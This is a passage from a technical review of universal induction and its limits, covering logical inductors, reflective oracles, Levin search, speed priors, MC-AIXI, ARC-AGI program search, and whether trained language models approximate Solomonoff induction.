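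*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, replaces consistency with a weaker requirement. It describes a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The price of a share is the market's probability for the statement. Every day a theorem prover settles more statements, and traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program whose daily running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

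Suppose the market keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.30, for digits too far along to calculate in time. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share each day gains 0.20 a day on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The price must therefore settle near 0.10, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

The main theorem is that a program can compute such prices. It simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and each day looks for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. These daily prices exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly with the price.

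This definition takes a few sentences, and unlike Solomonoff induction it can be implemented exactly, by a program that computes each day's probabilities in finite time. It is probably the best example in this literature of a short program with very general guarantees. But the guarantees concern the long run and put no useful limit on how many days the market needs, and the program is far too slow to use. The definition also requires new choices of a proof system, a limit on the traders' speed, and an order in which to admit them. That order favours some patterns early on, much as a reference machine does. The program also produces only probabilities, so an agent would still need a rule for acting on them.

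### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Other researchers still assume unlimited computing power but try to include the agent in its own hypotheses. Two players who try to predict each other by running each other's programs will never finish, because each simulation contains the other. A halting oracle does not help, because it covers only ordinary programs, not programs that consult the oracle.

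Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a device that does answer questions about its own users. Given a machine $M$ and a number $p$, it reports whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability above $p$, where $M$ may consult the same oracle:

$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers 1}, \qquad P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers 0}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which removes the paradox. A machine could ask whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle meets the condition for all machines at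 once.

An agent can then choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the second player showed heads 60% of the time, the oracle's answer would lead the first player to show heads every time. The second player would then always show tails, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent result is that both players show heads half the time. In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, although the agents' definition doesn't mention equilibrium.

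*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that have to learn about each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game approach an equilibrium if each gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will really do. A large class of strategies with this property is hard to find, because adding the best response to the class changes what the players expect, which changes the best response, and so on. The class of strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute contains its own best responses, as well as every computable strategy. In games with unknown rules, players who use Thompson sampling become nearly certain, over time, to be playing nearly the best response to each other. All of this is limit-computable,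 because at least one reflective oracle is.

The extra condition adds only about a line to the definition, but more than one oracle satisfies it. If two drivers must choose a side of the road, one valid oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right, so a full definition must also include a procedure for approximating a particular one. A larger assumption is that all players, and the world itself, have access to the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally only insofar as a shared oracle is natural, and rival companies or animals have nothing like it. Wyeth and Hutter still think that AIXI with a reflective oracle is underappreciated. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would regard improving itself.

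The oracle alone does not solve the robot's problem either. It lets these learning agents represent rivals like themselves, but they still plan as if they will choose every later action.

### Predicting the agent along with the world

The simplest way to put the agent into the world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Researchers had generally assumed that this fails, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. The resulting agent, joint AIXI, treats its own actions as evidence, so programs that predict the actions well gain weight even if they are worse at predicting rewards. In one example environment, the reward is always a copy of the last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the full run of correct rewards shrinks to zero, while the probability given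 by ordinary AIXI's predictor stays above a fixed positive number.

The result is limited because the damaging actions come from an adversary and are incomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose them. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one also lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is an open problem whether this holds in environments that involve chance.

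*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a class of hypotheses that contains the agent, which joint AIXI lacks. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that prints both actions and observations and may query an oracle about the agent's own predictor. That predictor, $\rho$, is a weighted mixture of all these universes, as in Solomonoff induction. The oracle reports whether $\rho$ gives a particular next bit a probability above $p$, and may answer at random if the probability equals $p$. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and that its forecasts converge to the truth in every universe of the class, including those that contain agents using the predictor.

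This can correct the robot's mistake. An agent that plans one step ahead chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. Some universes include the wiring of the processor, so what the robot learns about processors affects what it expects itself to do. If those universes have most of the weight, it predicts that it will idle after the sale, values the sale at 1, and refuses. An agent that plans further ahead can make the mistake again. When it considers working after the sale, it treats "work" as something it has observed, which rules out the universes in which the processor can only idle. But the theorem that planning one step ahead is eventually as good as full planning depends on a condition that Meulemans and colleagues show is false for Solomonoff mixtures. Their alternative result requires agents to plan further and further ahead.

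Treating one's own choice as evidence is a substantial new assumption. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability $s$, it expects $2s$ from cooperating and $3-2s$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $s$ is above 75%. In standard game theory, the agent should defect whatever $s$ is, because its choice does not cause the opponent's. The prior makes cooperation more likely, since a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter program than a universe with two unrelated agents. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is right, and AIXI's original equation did not require an answer.

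The predictor's definition is still only a few lines long. A complete agent also needs a rule for how far to plan and a particular oracle, because several may fit. All agents that share the oracle must start from the same prior, and each may consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future. Reflective oracles would lift both restrictions, but they distribute the probability of stalled programs arbitrarily.

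The dependence on the prior also remains. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each policy is the best response and nothing the agents observe ever contradicts those beliefs. A robot convinced that any change to its processor would end all reward would refuse the harmful sale, but it would also refuse a free upgrade and never find out that it was wrong.

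## Whether limited computers can keep the generality

Oracles and joint predictors treat the agent as part of its world, but they still assume more computing power than any machine has. People who think intelligence is simple expect a limited machine to do roughly what AIXI does, but more slowly and less well. Their critics expect it to need many special methods, because it cannot try every program and needs knowledge about which ones to try. The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* compares hoping for a definitive understanding of problem-solving to hoping for one grand theorem for mathematics.

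Much of this disagreement is about how much more computation a short general program needs than a specialised one. Better hardware will soon make up for a factor of a thousand, but it will never make up for a factor of $10^{30}$.

### Sharing time among all programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general method for solving problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. Levin search, as Hutter (2002) describes it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. It checks every answer the programs print and stops at the first correct one.

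Suppose a 20-bit program can find and check the answer in 1,000 steps. Levin search then needs at most $2^{20} \times 1{,}000$ steps, or about a second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. If the shortest suitable program has 40 bits, the limit is 13 days, and if it has 100 bits, the limit is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years.

The multiplier $2^\ell$ stays the same however large the problem is. If the best program takes a thousand times as long to factor a longer number, so does Levin search. Apart from this constant multiplier, Levin search is as fast as the best program for every problem of this kind, although its own code is very short.

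The factor also makes the choice of reference machine matter much more. A 100-bit translator adds at most 100 bits to a Solomonoff predictor's total loss, but it can slow Levin search by a factor of $10^{30}$ on every problem.

Hutter's own algorithm replaces this factor with 5. It starts from a slow program, or any other exact specification of a problem, and divides its time among three processes:

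- A tenth of the time goes to listing all proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the same problem within some time limit, the algorithm adds the program and its limit to a list.
- Another tenth goes to working out what those limits are for the input at hand.
- The rest goes to running whichever listed program currently has the lowest limit.

If $t_p(x)$ is the proven time limit of any correct program $p$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

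$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to work out the limit, which is usually short. Given only the schoolbook method for multiplying $n \times n$ tables of numbers, the algorithm will find one of the faster methods, which takes about $n^{2.81}$ steps. For large enough tables, it is then at most about five times slower than that method.

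Hutter's result partly answers the objection that better algorithms are often longer. He proves that the fastest program for a task is also among the shortest that provably solve it, because his algorithm adds only a fixed amount of code to the specification. But this short program is fast only because, each time it is used, it searches again for the longer program that it then runs. The search adds the constant $c_p$ to the running time, and $c_p$ doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof that fills one page of 3,000 characters, $c_p$ is more than $10^{7{,}000}$ steps.

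*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) states a bound for a related algorithm that has no exponential term, only the square of the proof's length inside an $O(\cdot)$. That notation hides constant factors. If the hidden factor were the same for every problem, the algorithm would find short proofs quickly, which would show that P = NP. The exponential term is therefore probably inside the hidden factor. Hutter had warned about such factors, pointing out that even $10^{42}$ counts as a constant.

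Neither Levin search nor Hutter's algorithm applies directly to an agent in an unknown world, because the agent cannot immediately check whether an action was right. Hutter says that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. In AIXI*tl*, each candidate program instead outputs an action and a proven lower bound on the reward it will earn, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. Hutter describes the result as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

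To consider programs of up to 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, AIXI*tl* needs around $10^{30} \cdot t$ steps per action. If each program may use a billion steps, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would take 40 trillion years to choose one action. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. Each tenfold increase lets AIXI*tl* consider programs 3.3 bits longer, so ten years of such growth would add about four characters.

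### Making slow explanations less likely

Speed priors change what the learner expects instead of how it searches. They give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

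Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the true sequence and takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. The total log loss of the speed prior after $n$ bits is then at most $20 + 2\log_2 n$, by the usual dominance argument. After a million bits of data, this bound is about 60 bits, compared with 20 for Solomonoff induction. Filan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for random sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

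If the program instead takes $2^n$ steps to print $n$ bits, the bound becomes $20+n$, which is worse than guessing every bit by flipping a coin. The prior is designed to give such sequences little weight. All the strings that take more than a billion steps to compute together receive at most a billionth of the total. This is reasonable if the world produces its patterns with little computation, but the learner may have far less computing power than the process that produced its data.

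Even with this sacrifice, computing $S_{Kt}$ may take doubly exponential time. One doubly exponential function, $2^{2^n}$, exceeds $10^{300}$ when $n$ is 10. Schmidhuber's original prior takes at most exponential time. Filan and colleagues prove that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's prior does take only polynomial time on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, and it predicts them well, but nobody had proved that it predicts random sources well.

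### What a learner in a hurry can find

A result from cryptography suggests that no algorithm can remove this limitation completely. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a secret key into a much longer string. Suppose it turns a 256-bit key into a million bits, and the generator and key together take 5,000 bits to describe. Solomonoff induction would lose at most 5,000 bits on the string, and a speed prior only slightly more. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if secure generators exist, a polynomial-time predictor can do hardly better than guessing on average once the keys are long enough. Most cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

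A fast general predictor must therefore miss some patterns that have short, fast programs. This is only weak evidence against intelligence having a simple core, because people cannot guess encryption keys either. The more important question is how a limited learner handles patterns it can partly predict.

Finzi and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they look for the program $P$ that minimizes

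$$\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

which is the length of the program plus the log loss it can expect on the data $X$. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining loss is what looks random to a learner with that time limit.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on simple cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The networks learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, because its rows contain moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways. The three rules have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but a limited learner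 has much more to learn from rule 54.

A further experiment with rule 54 bears on the disagreement. It compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing power, the direct network did better. It seems to have learned more about the shapes and their collisions as its computing power grew, so its description became longer. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the best program dropped sharply. That network had probably found the short rule and now had enough computing power to apply it 48 times.

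This result partly supports both sides. The short program was the best predictor once there was enough computation to run it, but below that point the best available predictor was a longer program full of special cases. Finzi and colleagues think the sudden drop is unusual. They expect that with natural data and realistic limits on computation, more computation will usually reveal more structure to learn. They also suspect that no single strategy can efficiently infer hidden causes from data in every kind of problem.

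To test such backward reasoning, they hid some cells in the starting row and trained a network to predict the row after four updates of rule 30. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were trying every possible combination of their values. When no shortcut exists, a trained network may do no better than the exhaustive search that makes Levin's method slow.

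These experiments show that a limited learner may need to know a lot, but not that its designers must write that knowledge down, since the same training method produced both the special cases and the short rule.

### Replacing programs with context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents the first practical agent based directly on AIXI's equation. The agent, MC-AIXI, keeps AIXI's planning and weighted mixture of hypotheses, but uses context trees as the hypotheses instead of arbitrary programs.

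A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits, called the context. A very small tree might use only the last bit, with separate counts of what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1. Larger trees can use longer contexts, and the length can depend on what the recent bits are. If a context has occurred $n$ times and a 1 has followed it $s$ times, the tree estimates the chance of a 1 as $(s+\frac12)/(n+1)$, which is close to Laplace's rule.

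Suppose the only hypotheses are the tree that looks at the last bit and a tree that ignores the past, with equal weights. The data are 01010101, preceded by a 1. The tree that looks at the last bit gives this sequence a probability of 7.5%, and the other gives it 0.1%. After these eight bits, the first tree has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives the correct next bit, 0, a probability of 89%.

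MC-AIXI does the same with every tree up to a chosen depth. Another paper by the same team, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), gives the formula that makes this affordable. At each branching point $n$ of the largest possible tree,

$$P_n = \tfrac12\,\text{KT}_n + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

where $\text{KT}_n$ is the probability of the data seen at that point if the tree stops there, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the values at the two branches if it continues. Half the weight goes to stopping and half to continuing, so larger trees start with less weight. At a depth of 96 there are more than $2^{2^{95}}$ possible trees, but each new bit changes the values at only 97 points. The agent can therefore compute its mixture exactly. It can do so because different trees share their parts, which arbitrary programs do not do in any similarly useful way.

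To plan, MC-AIXI samples possible futures instead of considering them all. It more often tries actions that did well in earlier samples, but still occasionally tries the others. In a version of Pacman, looking four turns ahead could involve up to $2^{104}$ futures, but the agent usually sampled 500.

The table shows results on eight small tasks. The last column comes from a simpler planner that tries each possible first action and then continues at random.

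| Task | Turns of experience | Search time per turn | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger behind a door | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
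| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible. MC-AIXI also matched or beat two other learning agents on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them. Proper planning made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, where the agent must listen for the tiger while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. On the other tasks, the agent succeeded mostly because it learned a good model.

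The ninth task was Pacman, with about $10^{60}$ states and a maze that the agent could only partly see. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its short memory may be part of the reason, because each turn takes 26 bits to record and the agent's trees used only the last 96 bits, or less than four turns.

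Veness and colleagues wrote that expecting the agent to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic. They also chose its memory, planning depth and rate of random exploration separately for each task. In principle, AIXI's equation makes random exploration unnecessary, but the agent could not plan far enough ahead to account for the value of exploring.

Later approximations, including those of Self-AIXI and AIQI, have also been applied only to small tasks. David Silver, who helped build MC-AIXI, later led work on AlphaZero, which combines a similar kind of search with a neural network and plays chess at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as an example of what a limited learner has to store. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are short, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play well.

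### Searching for programs with built-in concepts

A program search can keep a richer set of hypotheses if it has help in choosing which to try. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a common test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve.

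AlexNot, a system from 2026, attempts these puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, using an evolutionary search that keeps and modifies the more promising candidates. Pattern-matchers guide the search. They encode "core knowledge", the nearly universal human concepts such as movement, counting and sameness.

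AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize (2025), the top three entries in that year's contest scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on hidden puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winner, a neural system called NVARC, and reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, so the two systems apparently solve partly different puzzles.

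Scores have since risen far beyond this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles in December 2026, and that the best, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25%. It attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while taking the test. AlexNot is no longer competitive on accuracy, but its very low cost makes it a useful test of what search can do with good built-in concepts.

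Those concepts fit the test unusually well, because the designers restricted the puzzles to rules based on core knowledge. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on solving ARC-AGI-2 with programs in Python, a general-purpose language, which scored 1.67% on another hidden set. The systems differ in other ways too, and Trelis could only partly explain the low score. A small neural network can also start with few built-in concepts. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch on the puzzles, and it scored 44% on the easier first version but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

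Built-in concepts help so much because they shrink the search. Suppose a puzzle's rule combines five operations from a list of 32. Each choice takes five bits, so there are $2^{25}$ such rules, or about 34 million. If a general-purpose language needs 100 bits to define each operation, the same rule takes 500 bits, and there are more than $10^{150}$ programs of that length. The list makes little difference to Solomonoff induction, but a limited computer could not complete the search without it.

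### What the search itself can supply

The same kind of counting gives a rough estimate of how much of an answer search can supply. A search that tests $N$ candidates and keeps the one that works supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits of the answer. In 30 seconds, a processor that performs a billion steps per second can test at most $2^{35}$ candidates, so blind search could have given AlexNot at most 35 bits per puzzle. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second could supply about 85 bits in a year. The rest of the answer has to come from the designers, earlier learning, or data that shows whether a partial answer is on the right track.

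MC-AIXI gets most of its information from data. It does not search for the right tree, because its formula updates all the trees at once. The general scheme of mixing hypotheses and planning ahead came from AIXI. Restricting the hypotheses to trees made MC-AIXI fast enough to run, but it also rules out images and sound.

A more recent system gets this help from a trained network. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without stated rules or goals. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which large language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. This is close to AIXI's scheme, except that it uses one working program instead of a weighted mixture of programs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this method and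 95.35% with it, although Zeng and colleagues reran the games where it did badly and kept the better score for each.

The network's weights were the same in both cases, so the large improvement came from how Zeng and colleagues used the model, including the cycle of writing, testing and planning. But the cycle works only if the network proposes programs worth testing. A program for a game might easily take several thousand bits, and a blind search can find fewer than a hundred of those bits. The general scheme can therefore help a great deal, but only if the system already makes good guesses.

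Some of those guesses can come from earlier searches. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver of 2004, a practical descendant of Levin search, reuses programs that solved previous tasks. If a 300-bit solution consists of ten 30-bit parts, and the learner can tell when each part is right, finding it takes about $10 \times 2^{30}$ trials instead of $2^{300}$. A short general learner could then build up many special methods by itself, but only if its problems come in steps that are small enough to find and easy enough to check.

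## Whether trained neural networks approximate universal induction

Training a language model is also a search for a good predictor. It adjusts billions of weights to lower the model's log loss on the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge amount of text. Some researchers think the predictor this search finds approximates Solomonoff induction. If they are right, a few hundred lines of training code can already produce a limited version of that ideal on real hardware.

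### Predicting and compressing

The argument starts with arithmetic coding, a standard way to turn any predictor into a file compressor. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes how the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the piece for the actual next token and divides it again for the following token. If the predictor gives the three tokens of a short message probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, and the sender needs about four bits to specify a number inside it. The receiver uses that number and the same predictor to repeat the divisions and recover the message.

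Four bits is also the predictor's total log loss on this message. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the compressed size of a file of any length is approximately the total log loss, so training a network to lower its log loss trains it to compress. According to *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), researchers can use a model's loss to estimate how well it would compress sound, without writing the encoder. Solomonoff induction is the limit of this process. No computable predictor can beat its total log loss by more than a fixed number of bits, so no computable compressor can produce files shorter by more than that.

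In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) found that language models could compete with standard compressors on text, and also on images and sound, which the models had never trained on. On text, one of the models, Chinchilla 70B, clearly beat the common compressors gzip and LZMA2. The results for images and sound suggest that the models had learned patterns more general than language. But images and sound can both be compressed a lot by assuming that neighbouring values are usually similar, and a much narrower learner could discover that pattern.

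The receiver also needs a copy of the predictor. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so sending them cannot save space on any smaller collection of files. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the best model size depends on the amount of data and cannot grow without limit. The sender can avoid transmitting the weights if both sides start with the same untrained network and train it on each piece of the file after that piece is sent. The total message length is then the length of the training code plus the network's log loss on each piece, measured before it trains on that piece. The compressor is then the short training program, which computes the weights as it runs.

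### The argument from pretraining to universal AI

A network that trains on many different sources also learns to tell them apart. Suppose that 400 training sequences come from double-headed coins and 400 from fair coins. All of the double-headed sequences and about 50 of the fair ones start with three heads. About 425 of these 450 sequences continue with another head. Matching this frequency minimizes log loss, so after three heads the ideal network gives another head a probability of 94.4%. Bayesian updating gives the same probability if each kind of coin starts with a probability of one half, although nobody programmed the network to do Bayesian updating. The network's weights can stay fixed as it updates its predictions, because the sequence so far contains all the information it needs.

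Genewein and colleagues extend this argument to language models. Internet text comes from widely varied sources, so a network that predicts it well must infer the kind of source from the text so far. They suggest that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only predicts text, is a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Since prediction could also replace most of AIXI's planning, a large enough predictor with some explicit planning added might come close to a universal agent.

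They admit that the argument assumes the network can represent the ideal predictor and training can find it. They also admit that existing models still have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning. Continual learning matters a great deal here, because Solomonoff induction never stops learning, while a model with fixed weights can learn only from its current input and retains nothing from it afterwards.

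The argument also does not determine the weights of the mixture. If a kind of source supplies a millionth of the training text, a perfectly trained network gives it an initial weight of about one in a million, regardless of its program's length. Training on the internet would therefore produce a Bayesian mixture weighted by how much of each kind of text people happened to write. These weights would resemble the universal prior only if kinds of source with shorter programs supplied more of the text.

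### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length, running time and output length, and trained networks to predict the outputs. Short programs come up more often in such a sample. As the sample grows and the limits rise, the frequencies in the data approach the universal prior, and a network that matched them perfectly would be doing Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions behind that last step unrealistic, so they ran experiments to see how close real networks come.

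One experiment generated each sequence from a random context tree, a simpler kind of program and the kind of hypothesis that MC-AIXI uses. The context-tree formula gives the exact Bayesian predictions for these sequences, which are the best possible. The experiment tested several network designs in three sizes on 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, with trees that looked back up to 24 bits. Larger networks did better in every design. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, learned from examples alone to match the formula's predictions, which are an exact mixture over an enormous number of hypotheses.

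Larger networks also did better on the outputs of universal machines, and large transformers trained on these outputs could apply some of what they learned to other tasks. Nobody can compute the exact answer for such data, so the experiment cannot show how close the networks came to it.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose instructions with unequal probabilities, which raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that the data remain universal under mild conditions, because a different distribution over programs on one machine gives exactly the universal prior of some other machine.

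### Self-play with programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to choose the programs. It starts with two transformers with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a language much like the one Legg and Veness used, and the learner predicts the bytes they print. Neither network trains on any text, image or sound from the outside world.

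Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for programs whose outputs push the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Outputs that the learner already predicts well barely move the weights, and random bytes push them in unrelated directions, so both get little reward. If the generator were rewarded for programs that are hard to predict, it could simply write programs that print random bytes. A penalty also limits how far the generator can move from a fixed prior that favours short programs.

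They then measured the learner's log loss on natural data. It fell with the amount of computation $C$ roughly as

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where $E$ is a floor that more computation cannot lower. An exponent $b$ of 0.123, their result for web text, means that ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. The table compares their exponents with published ones for models that trained directly on similar data.

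| Data | Exponent with self-play | Exponent with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

Any fall in the loss is remarkable, since the learner had never seen a word of English or a photograph. But the exponents describe only how fast the loss approaches its floor, which should be higher for a learner that knows no facts about the world, so they do not show that self-play is as good as real data. The exponents are also unstable. The same images gave 0.145 with their bytes in one order and 0.066 in another. Cowsik and colleagues also used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about natural data did influence the training.

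The comparison with Solomonoff's recipe matters more for the dispute about a simple core. Cowsik and colleagues trained other learners on programs in the same language drawn from a fixed prior that favours short ones, and these learners improved much more slowly than those trained by self-play. Both methods can in principle produce every computable pattern, but a limited learner sees only a finite sample, and nearly all of a sample from the fixed prior is trivial. Among 164 million such programs, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7 but no Fibonacci numbers and no powers of 3. The self-play generator produced both within 512 rounds, while the fixed prior would need more than 53,000 rounds on average. The universal prior is an excellent starting point for a learner with unlimited computing power, but it is evidently a poor source of training data for a small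 network.

They also tried a hand-designed source of data, random grammars with nested phrases like those of human languages. It beat self-play on text and code but lost on images, music and speech. This is the usual trade-off between a specialised bias and a broad one, although the broad one, self-play, was still useful here.

The self-play learner could also learn new tasks from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It scored almost 100% on reversing strings and on recalling which items went together. In an addition task, it first predicted common bytes, then copied earlier ones, then made very uncertain predictions. After about four examples it added the lower four bits of each number correctly, and after eight it added the upper four correctly as well. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of being able to learn from examples in their input.

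Self-play also reduced the amount of data needed in later training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound to finish training, not counting the self-play itself, while one that began with random weights needed 496 million. The gap between their losses had narrowed considerably by the end. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that some of what models learn from natural data is general structure, such as copying and nesting, that computation alone can supply. All of their models have fewer than 25 million weights, so it is not yet known whether this holds at the size of current language models.

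### Close on average, far off in rare cases

Even a network that comes very close to the ideal on average may predict much worse than the ideal on a particular source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider any predictor whose total log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, is within $\eta$ bits of the best possible. They prove that its extra squared error, averaged over the sources, is at most a constant times $\eta$. On a single source with prior weight $w$, however, the extra error can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$.

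Their proof uses a predictor that is perfect except after one rare opening. Suppose this opening has a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, under the universal prior, and belongs to a sequence with a 20-bit rule. After the opening, the predictor ignores the rule and gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,000 steps. This raises its average total loss by less than 0.01 bits, too little to notice in training, because the opening almost never occurs. But on that sequence the predictor loses 10,000 bits, while exact Solomonoff induction would lose about 20. With a 30-bit rule, the predictor could make ten million such predictions with about the same increase in average loss.

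Solomonoff induction is universal because of its regret bound, and good average performance does not guarantee that bound. Li and Teng's theorem explains how a model could score very well on broad tests and still fail badly on an unusual problem with a fairly simple rule, though it does not prove that training produces such models. Someone who knows which rare problems matter can add more of them to the training data. Li and Teng show that the error stays moderate as long as no source is much more common in use than it was in training.

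### A preference for simple functions before training

Training data alone cannot explain why networks do well on inputs they have never seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, this is true even when the data come from random programs. The network or the training method must already have a suitable inductive bias.

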